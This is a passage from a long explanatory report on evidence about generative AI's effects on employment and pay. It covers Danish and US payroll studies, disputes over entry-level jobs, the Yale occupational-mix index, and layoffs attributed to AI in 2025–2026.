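Chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than similar workers who had no encouragement and did not use chatbots, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. When the economists compared changes in pay since November 2022, the difference was close to zero. Hours did not change either. The results were the same for daily users, early adopters and people who reported large time savings.

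The May 2025 version ruled out average effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025, quoting a news report on the study). The March 2026 update, with records up to December 2024, rules out only effects above 2%. So two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had changed the average user's earnings by no more than 2% in either direction. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had also changed by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces. Estimates for single occupations are much less precise, but none shows a clear effect.

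An average can hide losses. If one user in ten had lost 15% of their earnings and nobody else had lost anything, the average would have fallen by 1.5%, which is within the margin. Humlum and Vestergaard partly addressed this by asking people directly, and 97.7% of chatbot users said that AI had made no difference to their pay.

A more serious difficulty is that the method compares people who use chatbots with people in the same occupation who don't, so it can't detect effects that are equal for both groups. If AI had lowered the pay of all journalists by 5%, the comparison would not show it. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such effects and found that the 11 occupations' combined share of all Danish hours and earnings stayed at about 20%. Their sample of individuals also included only people who still worked in these occupations in June 2024, so it missed anyone who had lost such a job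 and left the field by then. To cover them, the economists separately followed everyone who had been at the workplaces before ChatGPT was released, including those who later left, and found no loss of hours linked to their employer's use of chatbots.

Comparing whole occupations avoids the first problem but risks confusing the effects of AI with those of other changes. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, which is not what one would expect if AI were replacing workers on a large scale.

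The content of people's work did change in Denmark. About 85% of chatbot users spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some workers had entirely new tasks. Teachers, including some who had never used a chatbot, tried to detect homework written by AI, and lawyers wrote rules for how their firms could use it.

Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. Pay for those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than for all other employed workers in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people take on work for which they lack experience. That may be right, but people often change occupation for better pay, and most workers in the comparison group had not changed occupation.

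### How freelancers could lose work while employees did not

The Danish tax records cover employees, and the 11 occupations do not include translators or illustrators, so the Danish study and the freelance studies could both be right. There are also good reasons to expect freelancers to lose work first.

A client on Upwork buys a finished text, so if ChatGPT can produce it, the client doesn't post the job, and nobody has to be dismissed. An employer buys someone's time and can use it for other tasks when one task gets quicker. Freelance jobs are often short and self-contained, with written instructions, much like the tasks in Noy and Zhang's experiment. An employee's job usually includes things that are hard to put in a prompt, such as knowing which customer is about to complain.

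Some of the new tasks that employees do with AI may be work that freelancers used to do. Suppose a company employs a marketer and pays a freelancer $100 each for ten product descriptions a month. With ChatGPT, the marketer saves a few hours a week and uses them to write the descriptions herself. Her pay and hours stay the same, so payroll data show no change, but the freelancer loses $1,000 a month. Marketers in the Danish survey reported prompting AI for product descriptions as a new task, but they weren't asked who had written the descriptions before.

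The Danish results may reflect how little time had passed. Employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, and two years is a short time in which to see that. Strong job protection is a poor explanation, since hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States. If time is the explanation, freelancers' losses were an early sign of what employees would face later. But if employees' jobs change as fast as AI takes over parts of them, the losses may remain concentrated among people who sell single pieces of work. The data up to 2024 can't show which is right.

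### What later data changed

These results describe early systems. The customer-support tool used GPT-3, the writing experiment used GPT-3.5, and the Danish records stop in December 2024, before many companies used AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. In the experiments, a person had to ask for each text or approve each reply. Much of the extra software that Eloundou and colleagues imagined now exists, so their 3% estimate for chatbots alone is out of date.

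But the 2026 Danish update also reports that, as in US payroll data, employment of early-career workers had fallen in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. Across the occupations studied, their share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8%.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that the drop was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Their margin of error allows a fall of up to a third of a point at those workplaces. Because those workplaces employed about 43% of the workers, this would account for at most about 0.14 points of the overall decline, or just under a quarter of it. The rest must have another cause, unless AI also affected employers that had not adopted it. For example, an employer can stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. Humlum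 and Vestergaard acknowledge that their comparison would miss such a hiring freeze.

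## The 2025 dispute over young workers in exposed occupations

In an interview published on 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he expected losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, and told AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" them.

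Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Weeks later Jim Farley, the head of Ford, went beyond Amodei's prediction about entry-level workers and said that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States.

The five years in Amodei's prediction end in May 2030, so it can't be proved wrong before then, though it could come true sooner. The one-year end of his range has passed without a surge in unemployment, which was 4.3% in the US in March 2026. His claim about half of entry-level jobs will be harder to check, because official statistics don't count entry-level white-collar jobs as a group.

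Amodei's account had shifted by May 2026, when *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he was "changing the narrative". In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). That is consistent with a forecast that runs to 2030, but rules out its fastest version.

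When Amodei gave his interview, there was little evidence either way about American employees. Three months later, a study of payroll records changed the debate. The journalist Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that the study made him consider changing his mind again.

### Following young workers through payroll records

The study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025, with the current version dated August 2026. Three Stanford economists, one of whom also worked on the customer-support study, wrote it using records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. This sample was large enough to examine groups too small for most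 surveys, such as customer-service agents aged 22 to 25.

They ranked occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, giving half weight to tasks that need extra software, and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners and many manual workers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment changed as follows, with November 2022 set at 100:

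| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the two most exposed groups of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| In the three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

If exposed employment had kept pace, it would also have reached 110. Instead it stood at 89, which is 19% lower. This 19% is the headline result, but it is a relative effect. The number of young people in exposed jobs fell by only 11%.

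Older workers in exposed occupations did not fall behind in this way. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore list the absence of widespread job losses as the first of their six findings.

The employment gap between young workers in highly exposed occupations and those in other occupations came from differences in hiring, not from firms dismissing more young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the others. Base pay hardly diverged, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

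Young and old workers may have fared differently because beginners mostly know what they learned from courses and textbooks, and language models learn from the same kind of text. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down, such as how to calm an angry client. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate how much each job relies on the two kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, but the link was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees.

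### From 13% to 19%

The headline figure has been 13%, 16% and 19% in successive versions, but the 19% uses a different measure from the first two. The 13% (data to July 2025) and the 16% (data to September 2025, in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's 2025 *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*) came from a statistical model that allows for shocks to each firm. The 19% comes from the simple comparison in the table, which already showed a 15% gap in July 2025. On that measure, the gap widened by 4 points in eleven months, not the 6 points between the first and last headline figures.

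The firm-level model controls for shocks that affect a whole firm. Suppose a bank has a bad year and cuts every group of its young staff by 10%. If banks employ many people in exposed jobs, the simple comparison will wrongly attribute the effect of the bank's bad year to AI. The firm-level model compares groups inside the same firm in the same month, so it shows no effect. If the bank instead cuts its young analysts by 20% and its young security guards by 10%, 80 of every 100 analysts and 90 of every 100 guards remain, and the model shows only the relative decline of about 11% for analysts.

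This stricter estimate is also the one that has held up worst. For the new version, the economists improved the way they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores, and filled in missing codes from workers' own job histories. The table shows the estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, relative to the least exposed group, in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size:

| | Most exposed group | Second most exposed group |
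|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11.7 | −10.5 |
| Same rules for choosing firms, data to June 2026 | −5.3 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| Looser rules, data to June 2026 | −6.8 | −11.3 |

The second most exposed group still shows a clear fall, but the estimate for the most exposed group has roughly halved, even though AI improved a great deal in the meantime. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the largest fall in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish the comparison, but it appears in the last section of a long appendix, while the abstract leads with a figure calculated without a statistical model. That figure is easier to understand and check, but more open to the objection that firms with many exposed jobs had other problems.

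Their conclusions have also become more cautious. In the first version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) called their results early evidence consistent with AI having a "significant and disproportionate impact on entry-level workers". In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest version, they say that the patterns are descriptive and that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson sounded more certain that the gap itself is real when he told Fortune (2026) in June that "whatever it is, it's not going away".

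### Automating and augmenting uses

If AI caused the gap, young workers should lose out mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them, not where they use it to improve their own work. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET and classifies them. Asking Claude to write a whole report counts as automation, while asking for comments on a draft counts as augmentation.

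The economists then compared occupations on automation, augmentation and overall use of Claude for each occupation's tasks, all at once. Where automation was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical occupation and a clearly above-average one), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Augmentation made no clear difference for the young, but it was associated with growth about 2 points faster for workers aged 41 to 49.

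This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, because it is hard to see why higher interest rates would hit young people specifically in jobs where Claude users hand over whole tasks. The results were similar with Anthropic's later data, up to April 2026.

But Claude's users are not typical workers, and Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* notes that coding dominated their conversations. Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same employment analysis with logs from different AI platforms. Changing only the platform nearly doubled the estimated effect, and logs from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave effects in opposite directions. When they reweighted the logs to match the actual workforce, the estimates shrank by 42 to 93%. This criticism doesn't apply to the 19% gap, which is based on exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* rather than chat logs.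 The contrast between automation and augmentation does rely on chat logs, so it deserves less confidence than its small margins of error suggest.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini compared employers rather than occupations, using online résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By that measure, 10,599 firms (3.7%) were adopters. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell behind junior employment at other firms, while senior employment kept growing. As in the ADP data, the adopters mostly hired fewer juniors and did not dismiss more of them.

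This seems to conflict with the Danish study, in which the drop in young workers was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but the two measures of adoption are very different. A firm that hires a specialist to build AI into its operations is more likely to be redesigning jobs than one that lets its staff use ChatGPT, perhaps only to write emails faster.

Such a firm may also differ from others in ways that affect junior hiring. Technology companies are more likely to place these advertisements, and many of them had overhired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare employers because ADP's firms are anonymous, but they warn about this problem in all such studies. They also warn that firms may freeze junior hiring before they adopt AI, a problem that limits the Danish results too. The first problem would exaggerate the effect of AI, and the second would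 hide part of it.

In a cruder comparison between states, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most for their size, and fell least in the states that use it least. That fits the idea that AI caused the decline, but states that use a lot of AI also tend to have many technology companies.

### Interest rates, technology hiring and tax

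Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, made the best-known case against blaming AI in Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*. They thought a more likely cause was "the sharpest monetary policy tightening cycle in four decades". The US central bank raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and employment in exposed jobs began to fall months before ChatGPT came out, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Firms that can't borrow cheaply tend to stop hiring before they dismiss people, which affects newcomers first. Google sells AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't change when employment began to fall.

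Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accepted that interest rates affect overall employment, but not that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their main test uses an existing measure of how strongly each occupation's employment reacted to interest rates before 2020. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, are generally less exposed to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations.

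The table shows what happens when the economists allow for this and other differences between occupations. The figures are for workers aged 22 to 25 and compare only the most exposed group with the least exposed, so they differ a little from the 19%:

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
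| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes the results almost not at all. The economists acknowledge that the measure mostly reflects how rates affect industries that make or build things, and may miss what happened in 2022 to software firms that depended on cheap money from investors. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening until at least mid-2026 even though rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell.

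A related explanation is that technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. The economists tested this by dropping every computer occupation, which hardly changed the estimate, and by dropping firms in information technology and computer systems design, which made it only slightly smaller.

The same test applies to a change in tax law. Until 2022, an American company could deduct all its research spending, including software developers' salaries, in the year it spent the money. After that, it had to spread the deduction over five years, with only a tenth allowed in the first. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it would have owed 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, though it had already spent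 the money. The change gave companies a good reason to hire fewer developers, but not fewer receptionists or bookkeepers. Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States in July 2025, and the gap has widened since.

These tests show that technology hiring and tax can't explain the gap in other occupations, but they don't rule out either as a cause of the fall in jobs for young programmers, whose prospects have drawn most of the press attention. Some of that fall probably had nothing to do with AI.

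### The decline before ChatGPT

The hardest objection to answer is that employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this when they traced their own data back to 2018. During the pandemic, people in exposed occupations could often work from home, and young workers' employment in those occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. This relative employment peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points.

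They answer that the first 13 points of the fall only undid the pandemic boom. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. If nothing else had been going on, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

That answer is reasonable, but the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain if AI is the cause. The fall was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over 5 points a year, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or a little under 5 a year. AI may have taken over as the cause just as the pandemic boom finished unwinding, though that would be quite a coincidence. Or a slower change, such as a growing surplus of graduates, may have caused the decline throughout.

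Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite work by Frank and colleagues, who found that exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT. Workers in these jobs normally face a much lower risk of unemployment than others, but that advantage began to shrink sharply in early 2022. The timing is also uncertain in government hiring data. A study by Tucker for the US Census Bureau found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) noted that some of the trends may have started earlier. An immediate fall is a slight reason to doubt that ChatGPT was the cause, because few employers could have reorganized work around a chatbot within weeks.

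SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain "beginning in 2022". ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

### Graduates, remote work and national surveys

Allowing for education shrinks the gap more than anything else. It cuts the estimate from about 18 points to 9, with a margin of error that includes zero. In a larger set of firms that the economists could follow only from 2021, it cuts the estimate from 19 points to 6.

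Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so if something else has gone wrong for young graduates, such as schooling lost during the pandemic, the lower figure is closer to the truth. But if AI is best at what people learn in formal education, allowing for degrees removes some of the effect the economists are trying to measure. The data can't easily separate these two explanations because more and less exposed occupations overlap little in their share of graduates. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35% graduates.

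Some evidence favours the second reading. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, a pattern that lost university teaching can't explain. But in occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell generally, and exposure made less difference.

*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau paper of September 2026, avoids part of the problem by comparing graduates by what they studied. It reports that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This may also explain why base pay looked so stable in the ADP records. A computer-science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less than she would have as a programmer,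 but she doesn't lower programmers' pay.

Remote work is another possible explanation, since managers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely see. Using data from online profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work removed much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on the ADP records, the link with AI got stronger and the link with remote work disappeared. One possible reason for the difference is that the first team defined "junior" by job level and the second by age.

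Finally, ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and have more workers in exposed occupations, so they don't represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points, with a margin of error running from a gap of 5.5 points to a slight advantage for the exposed workers. On this evidence, the national effect up to 2024 was much smaller than in the ADP sample.

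The difference comes mostly from education, health and public administration, where the ADP records show a gap of 7 points, while the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25 points faster than others. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points. Part of the difference comes from a revision to how the survey counts immigrants, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young people who would once have joined ADP's clients may also now work elsewhere. Young office workers probably did lose ground in industries based mainly in offices, but 19% is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

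### The Yale index

The Budget Lab at Yale approached the question from the other end. Its researchers asked whether the mix of occupations in the whole American workforce was changing unusually fast. They measured this with a dissimilarity index. To calculate it, one takes each occupation's share of employment at two dates, adds up the changes without regard to their sign, and divides by two. Suppose an economy has only three occupations:

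| Occupation | Share before | Share after | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 40% | 35% | 5 |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 |
| Builders | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 10 |

The index is half of 10, or 5 percentage points, because every point that one occupation loses is a point that another gains. This means that 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

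The index does not show why the mix changed, or whether anyone became unemployed, but it can be used to compare periods. The Yale researchers calculated it month by month from ChatGPT's release, then did the same for the years when computers and the internet were spreading through workplaces. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) explains that, in the first report, the mix was changing a little faster than in the earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before AI was in wide use. The share of people working in highly exposed jobs had also stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from such jobs.

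Later updates have said much the same:

- In early 2026, the researchers found no acceleration in the mix, and people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer, as Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, reported.
- With data to March 2026, there was still no significant change on either measure, according to Fortune.
- On 14 October 2026, the lab reported no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

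Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, told Rogelberg that weak hiring had more ordinary causes, including higher interest rates and the hiring surge that followed the pandemic. She expected the next real test to come in a recession, when firms would have a stronger reason to replace people. She also cautioned that people who keep their jobs tomorrow could still lose them in five years.

A similar early finding came from Economic Innovation Group (2025), which reported in August 2025, the month of the first payroll study, that workers in highly exposed jobs were better paid and less likely to be unemployed than others. But they were also better educated, and educated workers usually do better, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether AI had made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

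### How both findings can be true

The Yale index counts the jobs in each occupation, regardless of who holds them. Suppose 4 of the 40 clerks in the example are under 26. Employers stop replacing the young clerks who leave, so their number falls to 3, while the number of older clerks rises from 36 to 37. Young clerks now hold a quarter fewer jobs, but the index is zero because there are still 40 clerks in total.

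Young workers in exposed occupations are too few to move the index much, even if nobody older takes their place. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed occupation groups in 2022, which is less than 6% of all workers. Their number fell by 11% while total employment grew by 6%, so their share of employment fell by less than one percentage point in three and a half years. The index would rise by at most that amount, and people change occupations for many other reasons. The researchers acknowledged this limit in Brookings, writing that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would notice if the house were burning down.

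The other Yale measures have a similar limitation because they are based on unemployed people's previous jobs. A graduate who has never been hired has no previous job, so the calculation leaves out the exposure of her chosen occupation.

The researchers did look for an effect on beginners by comparing workers aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 34. According to Tom's Hardware, the two groups' occupations differed about as much as they had a decade earlier, though the sample was small. This comes closer to contradicting the payroll study. But the index is based on the Current Population Survey, a government survey that includes few people of any one age in any one occupation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

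If young people's employment in exposed occupations kept falling at its average rate since November 2022, it would be about 22% below its starting level by May 2030. That is less than half the fall Amodei predicted, although these are not exactly the jobs he meant, and AI has improved so quickly that the past rate may be a poor guide. The 10–20% unemployment he predicted is further off still, because these workers are a small group. If half of them lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by less than 3 points, to about 7%. To reach even 10%, the losses would have to spread to workers over 25, who showed little sign of them up to June 2026.

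## Layoffs blamed on AI and the wider labour market in 2026

US unemployment fell during 2026, even though American employers blamed AI for far more job cuts than ever before. They attributed 142,393 planned cuts to AI from January through November, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. Unemployment could still fall because these cuts were few relative to the 163.6 million people working in the US. In one week of September 2026, 197,000 Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefit, more than all the cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of the year.

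### Jobs and unemployment in late 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December, unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Payrolls fell by 6,000 from October, which the bureau treats as no real change. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Over the previous twelve months, payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 a month, with health care adding 30,000 of those. Economists quoted in Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses* (2026) found it confusing that payrolls and unemployment had both fallen.

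The year was somewhat worse than the unemployment rate suggests. Employment fell slightly, by about 120,000, and unemployment came down because about a million people left the labour force. If the share of adults working or looking for work had stayed at its November 2025 level, and none of the extra people had found jobs, the unemployment rate would have been about 5%. That is close to a worst case, since many people who leave the labour force retire or study. The bureau reports that this share has changed little since January, so most of the drop came before the large layoffs attributed to AI in the spring.

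Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9% to 2.4% in the year to November, which would be unlikely if office work were collapsing. But most new graduates are under 25. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at about 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the rate for workers in general, whereas graduates that age used to have a lower rate.

Other rich economies had access to the same AI systems, but their unemployment rates moved differently. During 2025 unemployment rose from 4.4% to 5.2% in Britain and stayed a little above 6% in the euro area. Britain raised employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage that April, which are more obvious reasons than AI for British employers to hire less.

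American employers also had reasons unrelated to AI to be cautious. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September 2026 for the first time in three years, and the war in Iran had made energy expensive. Employers' hiring plans that month were the lowest for any September since 2011, according to *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site. New claims for unemployment benefit were near their lowest since 1969. Few people were losing jobs and few were getting them, which favoured people already in work over those trying to start.

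### AI's share of announced cuts

The usual source for layoffs blamed on AI is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of the cuts American employers announce. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. Employers attributed 12,742 cuts to AI in 2024, or 1.7% of all announced cuts, and 54,836 in 2025, or 4.5%, based on the annual figures in Eastern Mirror's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). More than half of the 2025 total came in October, when employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025). In December 2025, they attributed 142 cuts to AI.

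The monthly figures for 2026 are:

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | about 15,300 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | about 3,950 | 9% |
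| October | 43,994 | about 1,270 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Most of the figures up to August come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) and the firm's earlier monthly reports. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网, gives the November count and the total for the year. The rounded figures are estimates from published shares and running totals. For example, September and October together must account for 5,226 cuts, and November's count was a little over 16 times October's, which gives an estimate for each month.

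AI was the most cited reason for layoffs every month from March to July, but it was rarely cited in August, and the count didn't recover until November. AI systems did not get worse during that time, so the count is a poor measure of what they can do. It depends heavily on when a few large companies announce layoffs.

In November, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The company is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those cuts were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger attributed them to AI, one company's plan for the years to 2030 made up over half of the month's AI total.

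AI's share also rose because the total shrank. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, mostly because the federal government had cut its workforce heavily in 2025. Without roughly 300,000 government cuts, AI's share for 2025 would have been about 6%, so the rise to 21% is still large.

### How a cut comes to be counted

Challenger records the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. If a company announces a range or a plan lasting several years, Challenger counts the announced figure in the month of the announcement. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges and publishes notes on economic data, calls the figures "job cut intentions", a fair description of plans not yet carried out.

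Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July classes job cuts as "Technological Update (possibly AI)", rather than AI, when an employer names new technology as the main reason and only hints at AI. Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger classed all of it as AI. After adopting software from a company that advertises its AI tools, Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nurses who reviewed whether treatment was necessary. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger classed the 12 jobs as possibly AI.

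All of Visa's cuts count because of a general statement about the future, while 12 nurses who lost their jobs after a specific piece of software arrived don't count at all. The rule is reasonable for a firm that has to classify hundreds of announcements without investigating them, but it measures what companies choose to say.

Companies have started to attribute layoffs to AI more openly. Challenger labelled 20,219 cuts "possibly AI" in 2025 and 12 in the first eight months of 2026. AI-attributed cuts were 160% higher in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, but the increase is about 90% if the "possibly AI" cuts are added to both years. A good part of the apparent surge may therefore come from a change in companies' wording.

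The count also misses jobs lost without an announcement, such as when a company stops hiring juniors or a client stops paying a translator. But it can overstate layoffs too. Procter & Gamble's planned reduction of 20–30% over four years is about 5–9% a year, and many employers lose that share of their staff annually to resignation and retirement. The company could reach its target with few dismissals, yet the plan would still appear in the count as thousands of job cuts in November 2026.

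### Block and two reversals

In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, told shareholders that AI tools had changed what it means to build and run a company. He said the business was growing and that he would rather make one large cut than several small ones. Block's shares rose by more than 20%. The planned cut of more than 4,000 jobs was nearly as large as Challenger's total count of AI-attributed job cuts for February.

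Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and about three times as many by 2023. After the announcement, Dorsey conceded that the company had hired too many people during the pandemic. When Block cut 931 jobs a year earlier, he had told staff that the aim was not to replace people with AI. AI coding tools improved a great deal between the two announcements, so both explanations could have been true. But Block had grown so much that it had scope to cut jobs regardless of what AI could do, and even after the cut it was about 50% larger than in 2019.

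More is known about the outcomes of two earlier cases. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting human agents again. Klarna kept the assistant and did not return to its former size. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot. Its union said call volumes were rising, and within weeks the bank apologized and offered the workers their jobs back.

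Both companies had cut customer service jobs, a kind of work where early experiments found some of the clearest gains from AI. Their managers saw that the tool worked but overestimated how much of the job it could do. When a company cites AI in a layoff announcement, that is evidence of what its managers expect, and they can be honestly mistaken.

### Is AI an excuse?

Critics accuse companies of blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better than admitting to weak sales or bad planning. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He thought this was why companies had gone from hedging about AI's role to citing it aggressively.

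If companies were only relabelling other cuts as AI cuts, AI-attributed cuts would rise, cuts for other reasons would fall by the same amount, and the total would not change. Something close to this happened through August 2026. AI-attributed cuts were about 106,000 higher than in the first eight months of 2025, when they came to about 10,400, judging by Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025). Total cuts outside government fell by 89,000, so cuts for all other reasons fell by about 195,000, or a third.

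That pattern could reflect relabelling, or real AI cuts in a year when employers otherwise had less reason to dismiss people. Technology companies provide a better test, because Challenger reported in July that few AI-attributed cuts had come from other industries. Technology companies' total cuts rose by 53,000 in the same eight months. If they made nine in ten AI-attributed cuts in both years, their AI-attributed cuts rose by about 95,000. Relabelling could then explain at most 42,000 of that rise. The other 53,000 were additional cuts, though the companies may have made those for reasons other than AI too.

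One such reason is that AI is expensive. CME Group quotes Challenger as saying in April that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". A company that dismisses programmers to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but AI is not doing the programmers' work. Such cuts would stop if the spending stopped, however capable AI became.

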